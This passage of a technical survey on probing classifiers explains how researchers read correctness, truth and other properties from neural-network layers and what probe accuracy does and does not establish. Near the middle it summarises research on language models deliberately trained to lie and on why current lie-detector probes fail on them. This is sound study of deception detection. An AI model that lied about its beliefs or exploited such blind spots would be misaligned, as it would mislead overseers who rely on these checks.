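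Probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer even in a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio also probed a small network for the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Before training, when the network's weights were random, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% on the way through it. The largest drop came at the first ReLU. A linear step can't help a linear probe, because any weighted sum of the step's outputs is also a weighted sum of its inputs. A ReLU can help, even when the weights before it are random. After training, the error fell at every stage except the linear part of one fully connected layer, before its ReLU, where it rose slightly.

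Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault that did not show in the training loss. They built a digit classifier with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, which was too deep to train in the ordinary way. They then added a skip connection that carried the signal past the first half of the network, which allowed the network to learn. They expected the second half to become useful first, but did not know whether the first half would follow.

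After 2,000 training steps, the probes showed no useful signal passing through the first half. Its weights were not zero, but the network had learned to bypass it. Someone watching only the loss would have seen it fall and might have assumed that all 128 layers were contributing. Each layer in the first half receives only the previous layer's output, so by the data processing inequality, label information lost early in that half can't be recovered later in it. The second half can still classify digits because the skip connection supplies a separate copy of the signal.

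### Language models

In language models, the accuracy of a probe trained to tell whether an answer is true or correct usually rises through the early layers, levels off in the middle or somewhat later, and falls towards the output. The output layer has to separate possible next tokens, and the training loss doesn't directly require the last activations to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Lee and colleagues measured profiles for the base versions of three families of models, and Aiersilan measured them for versions of the same families that were tuned to follow instructions and compressed to four bits per weight. TruthfulQA contains questions with tempting wrong answers, HaluEval contains correct and hallucinated replies, FaithDial contains conversations in which someone seeks information, and FEVER contains claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The table gives the best layer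 for a linear probe, with its AUROC in brackets.

| Study and data | Llama-3.1-8B (32 blocks) | Mistral-7B (32 blocks) | Qwen2.5-7B (28 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, TruthfulQA | 14 (0.937) | 16 (0.940) | 18 (0.943) |
| Lee and colleagues, HaluEval dialogue | 12 (0.963) | 14 (0.960) | 18 (0.961) |
| Lee and colleagues, FaithDial | 13 (0.951) | 14 (0.955) | 18 (0.957) |
| Aiersilan, TruthfulQA | 13 (0.914) | 16 (0.904) | 19 (0.915) |
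| Aiersilan, HaluEval questions | 15 (0.998) | 18 (0.998) | 19 (0.997) |
| Aiersilan, FEVER | 17 (0.955) | 14 (0.960) | 20 (0.921) |

The two studies agree well on the best layer, which is 38% to 56% of the way through Llama and Mistral and 64% to 71% of the way through Qwen. The exact layer matters less than the region, because scores are nearly flat around the peak. On the HaluEval questions, for instance, probes on Llama score about 0.998 from block 12 to block 24. Aiersilan also tested simple synthetic statements, for which Llama's best layer was the last one, but only because several late layers scored 1.000 and the last happened to rank first. Always using block 15 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 20 in Qwen would lower AUROC by at most about 0.02.

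The drop in AUROC towards the output varies with the dataset. Averaged over Lee and colleagues' three models, AUROC was 0.940 at the best layer and 0.895 at the last on TruthfulQA, and 0.961 and 0.936 on the HaluEval dialogues.

In all these tests, the models read answers supplied by the datasets. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, instead tried to detect wrong answers that the models had written themselves. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, maths problems and medical exam questions, and compared probes at different layers, both before the model answered and near the end of its answer. The table gives the median best layer across the three datasets.

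| Model | Layers | Before answering | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 (68% of depth) | 19 (68%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 (69%) | 25 (69%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 53 (83%) | 57 (89%) |

The peak in the largest model is much later than in any of the earlier results. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting from the end of the network instead, because all six medians lie 7 to 11 layers before the output. However, three sizes of one model family are not much evidence for a general rule, and each median covers only three datasets. In one of the nine combinations, the position of the best layer is largely luck, because the smallest model's linear probe had an AUROC of 0.514 on the medical questions, barely better than guessing.

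The subject of the questions also affected the profile. After the models had answered, the median best depth was 68% for trivia, 69% for maths and 89% for medicine. The median distance from the output also varied, at 15, 9 and 3 layers respectively.

Within one model, profiles can have different shapes depending on the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports several shapes for Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy in predicting whether an answer is correct peaks in the middle of the network, while accuracy in telling a refusal from a wrong answer keeps rising to the deepest block, where the AUROC is 0.944. A label for the model's training cutoff becomes readable early and stays readable. For correctness on obscure questions, the differences between layers are so small compared with the noise that almost any layer could be the best.

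A linear probe can predict a model's choice of answer from layers well before the output. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used linear probes to predict whether a model would label a statement "True" or "False" from activations just before it gave the label. Accuracy peaked about halfway through each network, around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, and the choice remained readable in later layers. The pattern was similar under three different sets of instructions. The later layers may still have helped produce the answer, even though a probe could predict it earlier.

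### Calibration before and after solving

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* measured how the calibration of correctness probes changes with depth. It sampled every eighth layer in five models, first after a prompt asking the model how likely it was to solve a problem, and again after the model had answered and been asked whether its answer was right. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) for Llama-3.1-8B.

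| Questions | When | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Before | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Factual | After | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Logic | Before | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Logic | After | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Maths | Before | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Maths | After | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Calibration is best at layer 16 in every row and worse at the last layer. It improves at every layer when the model answers first, though by only 0.01 at the last layer for factual questions. The other models mostly follow the same pattern, but on logic questions, for example, Mistral-Nemo-12B's error at layer 16 rises from 0.16 to 0.18 after it answers.

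The sampled layers stop at 32, which is Llama's last layer but only halfway through Qwen3-32B. The results therefore can't show whether calibration declines near Qwen3-32B's output, and they leave out the layers in the fifties where Mrykhin and Malykh found their best results for the same model.

Worse calibration sometimes, but not always, means that a layer contains a weaker signal. In Llama, the ranking of answers to factual questions also declines after solving, from an AUROC of 0.79 at layer 16 to 0.66 at layer 32. But in Qwen3-14B on logic questions, AUROC rises slightly between those layers, from 0.78 to 0.80, while calibration error increases from 0.17 to 0.24. A monotone correction might fix the later probe's less accurate probabilities.

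### Why accuracy falls near the output

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* suggests that a model encodes information about correctness before it makes its final prediction. If so, the last layers would mainly choose the next token, which may not require a clear signal about whether the whole answer is right. The refusal profile in Qwen3-1.7B fits this idea, because a refusal depends on which words come next, and probes on the last layers predict it best. But this is only a correlation. A proper test would change what the last layers have to produce and check whether the profile changes too, which none of these studies did.

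Part of the decline comes from how researchers fit the probes. In Lee and colleagues' tests on instruction-following models, a stronger penalty raised AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 at the best layer and from 0.889 to 0.921 at the last layer. This narrowed the gap between the two layers from 0.046 to 0.036.

The last layer might also encode the same information non-linearly, in which case a probe with curved boundaries should recover what the linear one missed. Lee and colleagues tried a small neural network on the last layer, and it scored 0.908, lower than the well-regularised linear probe. This is evidence against a simple non-linear encoding, although a larger or better-tuned network might have found more.

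*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested whether information is lost between a network's last activation and its output scores. The prompts listed six entities, each with a task, followed by distracting words and a question about one entity's task. A probe could often find the correct task in the activations even when the model gave the wrong one. This does not necessarily mean that the output step discards the correct answer.

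They show with a small example why this doesn't follow. Suppose the correct label Y is 0 or 1 and the model's logits for the two classes are 0 and Y − 2. The second logit is −2 or −1, so the model always predicts class 0 and is wrong whenever Y is 1. But the second logit determines Y exactly, so the logits still contain all the information about the label.

Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted one classifier to the last activation and another to the logits of the 25 possible tasks. They used Pythia-1.4B, a model whose developers published copies saved throughout training. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the two classifiers had almost the same loss. The difference was −0.007, in favour of the logits, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. The test detected no loss of information, but it was weak. The classifiers had only 20 training examples per task, and the test prompts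 used new wording. The classifiers found the correct task 14% and 18% of the time, about as often as guessing among the six listed tasks. The test also concerns the step after the last layer, so it can't explain why accuracy falls between the middle layers and the last one.

### Probes during training

The decline in probe accuracy in the late layers can develop during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared the best layer with the last one at seven points in the training of Pythia-1.4B. The gap in accuracy widened from each point to the next and reached 0.317. The architecture stayed the same, so it can't be the only cause. At the end of training, a probe on the last layer still identified the correct task out of six 2.3 times as often as random guessing would.

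Comparing probes over the course of training takes the same care as comparing them across layers, because a probe's accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to what the model can do. In an early comparison of this kind, Alain and Bengio probed Inception v3 at four points during its two weeks of training. At the start every probe had an error of about 100%, and the errors fell as the network learned. Alain and Bengio also used the probes to test whether an auxiliary branch, an extra classifier attached partway through the network to help training, learned faster than the main one. It was only slightly ahead.

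For the entity-and-task problem, Ravulapalli and Chadha probed a fixed middle layer throughout the models' training. Accuracy rose in the larger Pythia models (1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters), ending between 0.65 and 0.71, but stayed close to chance in the smaller ones (160 million and 410 million).

A second implementation, with its own code and a layer chosen in advance, gave higher numbers for the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Probe accuracy rose from 26% to 97% over training, while the model's own answers reached only 61%. At the end of training, the probe found the correct task in 95% of the cases where the model failed. The last layer gave only 14% on prompts with new wording, so the result depends heavily on the layer and the prompts.

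Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether probe accuracy started to rise before the model's own accuracy, as it might if the model first learned to represent the answer and only later learned to use it. They detected no difference in timing. The gap between the two accuracies grew because probe accuracy rose faster and went higher. The test can't rule out an earlier start for probe accuracy, however, since the probe already did better than guessing at the first saved checkpoint.

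The mechanism is easier to see in a very small model. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained one-layer transformers on sequences such as France, Paris, Italy, Rome, in which the capitals were either both correct or both random. A model that detects whether the first capital is correct can predict the second more accurately, because it can use the memorised answer only when the sequence is correct.

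Whether a capital is correct depends on the country it is paired with, so the problem resembles XOR. If the activation is just one vector for the country plus another for the capital, no flat boundary can separate all the true pairs from the false ones. But in the trained model, the two vectors partly cancel when the capital is correct, so true pairs have shorter activations than false ones. The model then rescales each activation to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference that a linear probe can detect.

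Suppose, for simplicity, that every activation has a constant component of 1. The other components cancel to zero for a true pair and are −1 and 1 for a false pair, so the activations have lengths of 1 and √3. When each activation is rescaled to length 1, the constant component stays 1 for the true pair but falls to 0.58 for the false pair, so a threshold between the two values separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that their model needs the rescaling step to make true and false pairs linearly separable at the capital's position.

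The models first memorised the individual facts, within a few training steps, but took much longer to learn to separate true from false. Once they could, their predictions of the second capital improved. Ordinary language-model training therefore indirectly favours making truth readable, provided that true statements tend to appear together in real text, and false ones do too. Ravfogel and colleagues found some support for this clustering in annotated news articles. Two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if mentions were independent.

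Training after the initial stage can again change how accurately probes read a model. In OLMo-2-7B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that fine-tuning on example responses raised probe accuracy on the entity-and-task problem from 0.787 to 0.953 and cut the model's failures from 194 to 58 out of 400. Two further stages of training changed both figures very little.

A probe fitted before such changes may not work as well afterward. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed another model, Olmo-3-7B, through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems. The accuracy of a probe fitted at the start and left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they fitted a new probe at each checkpoint, accuracy fell only to 0.792. Refitting removed about half of the decline, so a researcher measuring how readable a layer has become needs to train a new probe at every checkpoint.

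## What a probe's accuracy does and does not establish

In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiments, a probe often found the correct task in a model's activations when the model itself gave the wrong one. An accurate probe isn't enough to show that the model had the answer and failed to use it. Accuracy is direct evidence only that the label is decodable, which means that a classifier can predict it from the activations. The claim that the network represents the property is stronger, because it means that the activations depend on the property itself and not just on something that accompanies it in the data. The claim that the network uses the property to produce its output is stronger still.

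A probe might separate true statements from false ones with 95% accuracy only because the true statements in the dataset tend to be longer. In that case, the probe is detecting length, and the network may not represent truth at all. Even if the network does represent truth, it may not use that representation when it generates text.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can be accurate because it has learned the task from its labels, with little help from the way the layer is organised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn this way. They probed ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers, for each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For comparison, they made a control task by drawing a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, matching the overall frequencies of the real tags. Every occurrence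 of a word got the same tag, so "dog" might be labelled a preposition throughout the data.

These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag. It has to guess on words missing from the training data. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
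|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags could easily come from memorising. Most of its hidden units are unnecessary for the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but with it the MLP's selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1.

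However, low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's extra accuracy comes from memorisation. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP scored 92.3% and a simpler bilinear probe 89.0%. The MLP's selectivity was −0.7, but Hewitt and Liang still thought it might be finding information about sentence structure that the simpler probe could not.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity, the gap between those two scores, it would rank worst of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. A high score on random tags reflects the activations as well as the probe, because the tags depend on which word is present and the activations encode that.

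Another useful comparison is with a network that has not learned the task. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's recurrent layers with untrained ones but kept the trained word vectors underneath. A linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% for the trained first layer. Most of that 97.2% is therefore weak evidence of what the recurrent layers learned. The gap was much larger for the bilinear probe on grammatical dependencies, which scored 79.9% untrained and 89.7% trained, presumably because a word's identity reveals less about its dependencies.

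Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's second layer gave a slightly lower tagging accuracy (96.6%) than the first but a higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to read there. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better.

### Information and ease of extraction

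Hewitt and Liang's approach favours simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is. If the aim is to find out how much information the activations R contain about a tag T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

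where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe's expected cross-entropy can never be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. English tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe with a cross-entropy of 0.50 bits would show that the activations contain at least 3.11 bits about the tag, while one with 0.23 bits would show at least 3.38. The better probe always gives the tighter bound.

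Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a layer that encodes the answer. They also question why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since learning words is part of learning a language. They point out that the best possible probe for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table.

But this argument makes probing pointless, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged. They studied BERT, an early transformer language model, which almost certainly produces different activations for any two different sentences. In principle, then, one could recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure only how much information English sentences contain about their grammar, which does not depend on BERT.

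Measurements by Pimentel and colleagues show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which assign each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's activations cannot contain less information about the tags than fastText vectors, yet in six of 11 languages the estimated information was lower for BERT. In Turkish, the remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Although they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data, the result still depended on what a probe could learn from a limited number of sentences.

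They concluded that researchers should try to measure ease of extraction. This is the right target because a network's later layers are also limited in what they can extract from earlier layers. The usable information that Xu and colleagues defined is one way to measure it.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how easily a probe can extract information from activations by treating probing as a messaging problem. Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, a probe can predict them and the message can be short.

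In their online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without any prediction. Then she and Bob each fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They refit the probe after each block. With K classes and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations)

where the sum covers all the later labels and p comes from the latest probe.

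Suppose we send 100 yes-or-no labels, the first 10 at one bit each. If a probe fitted to those 10 gives every later label a probability of 0.9, each later label takes 0.15 bits and the total is about 24 bits. In a different layer, the probe might still give each label a probability of 0.5 after 10 examples and reach 0.9 only after 50. The total would then be 10 + 40 + 7.6, or about 58 bits. Both layers end up with equally accurate probes, but the second needs 50 examples instead of 10.

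Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights in the code length. Weights that need little precision take fewer bits, so a simple probe takes fewer bits to send. The table shows their results for ELMo with the online code, using an MLP with two hidden layers. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
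|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, eight of ten probe designs were more accurate with random tags than with real ones. This is because a word's random tag is the same in every context, while its real tag can depend on context, which these vectors lack. But the random tags take far more bits to encode, because the probe has to learn each word separately. They took more bits than the real tags in all ten designs.

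Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. On another set of part-of-speech data, a probe reached 97.8% accuracy on the trained first layer and 95.7% on the untrained one, but the online codes took 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The online and variational codes don't always agree. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code for ELMo's second layer was slightly longer with the trained network than with the untrained one (56,800 bits against 54,300), while the online code was shorter (55,000 against 65,000). Both lengths also depend on the kind of probe used.

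### Confounds

A short code or high selectivity doesn't show that the network represents the property being probed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that it does. But if hallucinated answers are longer than correct ones, a probe that detects only length will also have high selectivity, because it will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

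The simplest way to check for a suspected confound is to measure how well it predicts the label by itself. Lee and colleagues did this with answer length for their hallucination probes. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on the HaluEval dialogues and 0.511 on FaithDial, at least 0.34 below the probes in every case. Length therefore can't explain their results, although some other difference in wording might.

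If the confound predicts the label, a researcher can measure how much the probe adds beyond it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations taken from a model's written reasoning and patched into another run. Its probes predict whether the patch will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success but removes any other relationship between the activations and success. The real probes beat the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

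Researchers can also test a probe on a form of the property that it has never seen. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models arithmetic problems with several steps and secretly replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. They used five kinds of error, such as adding one to the answer, multiplying it by ten or giving the wrong unit. Probes distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. Goel and colleagues then trained probes on four kinds of error and tested them on the fifth. In a separate test, they kept all versions of a problem together in either the training data or the test data. The probes still detected the errors in both tests, so they had not simply memorised particular problems or the surface marks of one kind of error.

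Yet the same probe scores barely predicted whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Each model solved some of the corrupted problems but not others, and the probe gave both groups similar scores. A probe can therefore detect errors in the prompt accurately without reliably predicting errors in the answer. This result doesn't rule out that the activations contain information about the final answer, because Goel and colleagues had trained the probe to detect corruption.

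Researchers can sometimes separate two properties that usually occur together. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes to predict which of four options a model would choose. The first option in an ordinary question is always A, so a probe could be detecting either an option's position or its letter. The researchers reassigned the letters without moving the options and tested the same probes again. Just after the last option, probes on the middle layers could still find the chosen option's position but not its new letter. The reverse was true of probes on the late layers close to the answer.

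Word overlap was another problem. In the simplest questions, the prompt names an object's colour and then asks for it, so the right option repeats an earlier word. The researchers therefore trained the probes for right and wrong options on school science questions. These probes also separated the options perfectly on the colour questions, but a detector of repeated words would have scored just as well, so that result doesn't show whether the probes detect correctness or repetition.

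Truth is especially hard to separate from what a model has reason to say. *when role playing do models believe what they say* compares two sets of statements on the same topics, one that a historical character would have believed and one that the character would not. All the statements are false by modern standards, so if a probe scores the two sets differently when a model plays that character, present-day truth can't explain the difference.

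To test a lie detector, researchers also need to know what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that existing models trained to lie often could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. They built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check by reading the models' written reasoning. Activation probes that detected lies that models told in response to prompts did much worse on these 13 models, perhaps because the probes had partly learned to detect the prompts that cause lying. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

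### Removing a property from the activations

To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, then removed the directions that the probe used. For a single direction w, this replaces each activation h with

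h − (w·h)w / (w·w)

A new probe may still find the property in what remains, so they repeated the process until a probe was at most one point more accurate than always choosing the most common label.

Removing directions can lower BERT's accuracy whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results when BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT's accuracy was 94% before any removal, and each activation has 768 numbers.

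| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

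A probe can find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing this information from the network does not harm its word prediction. Removing information about the broad part of speech does far more harm than removing random directions. Removing grammatical relations lowers word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but this is weaker evidence than it suggests, because removing 738 random directions does almost as much damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

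As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the removed property back as a separate input and retrained the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for the broad part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other useful information.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to that last step. When BERT predicted hidden words, as it was trained to do, removing the information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

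### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

This method depends on the probe finding the right directions. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that it may not, even when the property has its own features that separate the classes perfectly. This happens because training favours a wide margin, as it also does in unregularised logistic regression.

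Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for a person's gender and one for their profession. We want to remove gender and keep profession.

| Person | Gender | Profession | Activation | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| B | + | − | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| C | − | − | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| D | − | + | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first number alone identifies gender, with a margin of 1. But the direction (1, 1) separates the genders with a larger margin, 1.41, so a maximum-margin probe uses this direction. Removing it makes A and C identical, although they have different professions, while B and D still have different values for gender. A second round of removal would turn every activation into (0, 0).

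If performance falls after a property is removed, the cause may therefore be the loss of some other feature, and if it doesn't fall, the property may have survived. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that removal did more damage to the main task the more that task correlated with the unwanted property, until the classifier was only guessing. Elazar and colleagues also saw signs of incomplete removal in BERT. When they removed the broad part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered it to within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Their method removes only information that a linear probe can read, and the later layers could apparently rebuild the property from the rest.

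Researchers can also change the property's value instead of deleting it. Wong and colleagues replaced the component of an activation along the probe's direction with the value from a different prompt, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They report that the results support their account, in which a model first chooses an option and later finds its letter.

### Truth probes and an adopted persona

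*Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, November 2026) applied a removal test to truth probes. Ghosh asked Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models affirmed 41% to 89% of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes also scored these falsehoods as more true with the persona than without it.

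Removing the direction that the probes had found reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. If the models had used that direction to judge each statement, removing it should have undone most of the effect. For a model whose rate of affirming falsehoods rose from 5% to 65%, reducing the effect by 13% would lower the rate to about 57%. Ghosh also tried a truth probe at the position where the model gives its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

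The most natural interpretation is that the persona changes the answers mostly through some other mechanism, and that the truth score changes alongside them. But the removal may have been incomplete, and Ghosh tested only linear probes, so the models might still use a non-linear form of the same information. Ghosh is also less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. The result doesn't contradict Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment, in which replacing activations strongly affected whether a model called a statement true. They replaced whole activations, which contain much more than the direction a truth probe reads.

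### What a confidence score needs

A confidence score only has to predict whether an answer is right. Correctness must be decodable on new data, but the network doesn't have to represent correctness itself or use it. A probe that detects unfamiliar topics can still pick out answers to reject if the model makes more mistakes on those topics. Low selectivity isn't a problem either if the probe does well on questions it hasn't seen.

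Using a probe for more than prediction requires evidence beyond its accuracy. An engineer who hopes to correct answers by changing activations along the probe's direction needs evidence that the network uses that direction. A researcher who claims that a model knows it is wrong needs to rule out topic, length and wording as explanations for the probe's accuracy. These confounds also matter for prediction if they may change. A probe that relies on answer length could work well until a new prompt makes every answer short. Its test data should therefore include the variation in topics, lengths and wording that it will encounter in use.

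## A meta-model that scores confidence from probe outputs

Chen and colleagues built a white-box meta-model to detect an image classifier's mistakes from the outputs of probes on the classifier's layers. The meta-model's confidence score was much better than the softmax response when the classifier had been trained on faulty labels, but no better when the labels were clean.

### Building the meta-model

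Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as deer and trucks. They divided it into four parts.

| Images | Use |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | Training the base model |
| 10,000 | Training the probes and the meta-model |
| 10,000 | Tuning the settings |
| 10,000 | Final test |

They trained the base model, a ResNet, on the first part and froze its weights. Then they fitted a probe to the output of each of its 17 layers, counting each residual unit (two convolutional layers with a skip connection) as one layer. The last probe reads the network's final output. Each probe predicts what the image shows, not whether the base model is right, so it produces ten probabilities, one for each class. The probes produce 170 numbers per image in total.

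The method sorts every probe's probabilities by the base model's own ranking of the classes. The first number from each probe is its probability for the class that the base model chose, the second is its probability for the runner-up, and so on. If each probe instead listed its probabilities in a fixed class order, starting with aeroplanes, the position of the chosen class would vary from image to image, and the meta-model would have to learn a separate rule for each class.

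The meta-model takes the 170 sorted numbers and estimates the probability that the base model is right. Training one model on the outputs of several others is called stacking. For the meta-model, Chen and colleagues tried L2-penalized logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Trees can use combinations of inputs, such as a high probability for the chosen class together with a low one for the runner-up. A small neural network did about as well as the trees. Giving each probe a hidden layer of 100 units made many of the early probes more accurate but did not noticeably improve the meta-model.

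The meta-model needs data that the base model was not trained on, because a network fits its training images better than new ones. *Soft-Label Supervised Meta-Model with Adversarial Samples for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the base model gets every training image right. A meta-model trained on those images would have no wrong answers to learn from. Even if the base model got a few of them wrong, its outputs would look more confident on the training images than on new ones, and the meta-model would learn the wrong relationship between confidence and correctness.

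This split makes the base model less accurate. Trained on 30,000 images, it was right on 90.4% of the test images, compared with a reported 92.5% for the same network trained on all 50,000. That is about 210 more errors in 10,000 answers, which the meta-model has to offset by catching errors that the softmax response misses.

### A worked example

Suppose the meta-model uses only three numbers. Two of them, p₁ and p₂, are the probabilities that probes on two earlier layers give to the predicted class. The third, p₃, is the base model's own probability for that class. Training has produced the formula

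z = σ(−3 + p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The base model gives a probability of 0.70 to its answers for two images.

| Image | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Logit | Confidence z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.71 |

The softmax response is the same for both images, so it can't rank them. The meta-model gives the second image more confidence because the earlier layers already favoured the same class. A black-box meta-model would receive all ten of the base model's final probabilities, so it could separate the two images only if the other nine probabilities differed.

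These weights are only an illustration. If agreement between the layers were unrelated to correctness, training would push the weights on p₁ and p₂ towards zero, and the score would rank images in the same order as the softmax response.

### Results on CIFAR

Chen and colleagues tested the method under three conditions, always with clean test labels. In the first, all the other labels were clean too. In the second, they gave 30% of the base model's training images a randomly chosen wrong label, which lowered the model's test accuracy to 77.4%. They treated this as a stand-in for harder tasks, where a base model makes more mistakes. In the third, they also corrupted 30% of the labels for training and tuning the meta-model, as might happen if both sets of labels came from crowdsourcing.

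They also tested each score on a mixture of test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with entirely different classes. The base model can only choose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so its answer to every CIFAR-100 image is wrong and should get a low score. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, with the result for the mixture in brackets.

| Score | Clean labels | Noisy base labels | Noisy base and meta labels |
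|---|---|---|---|
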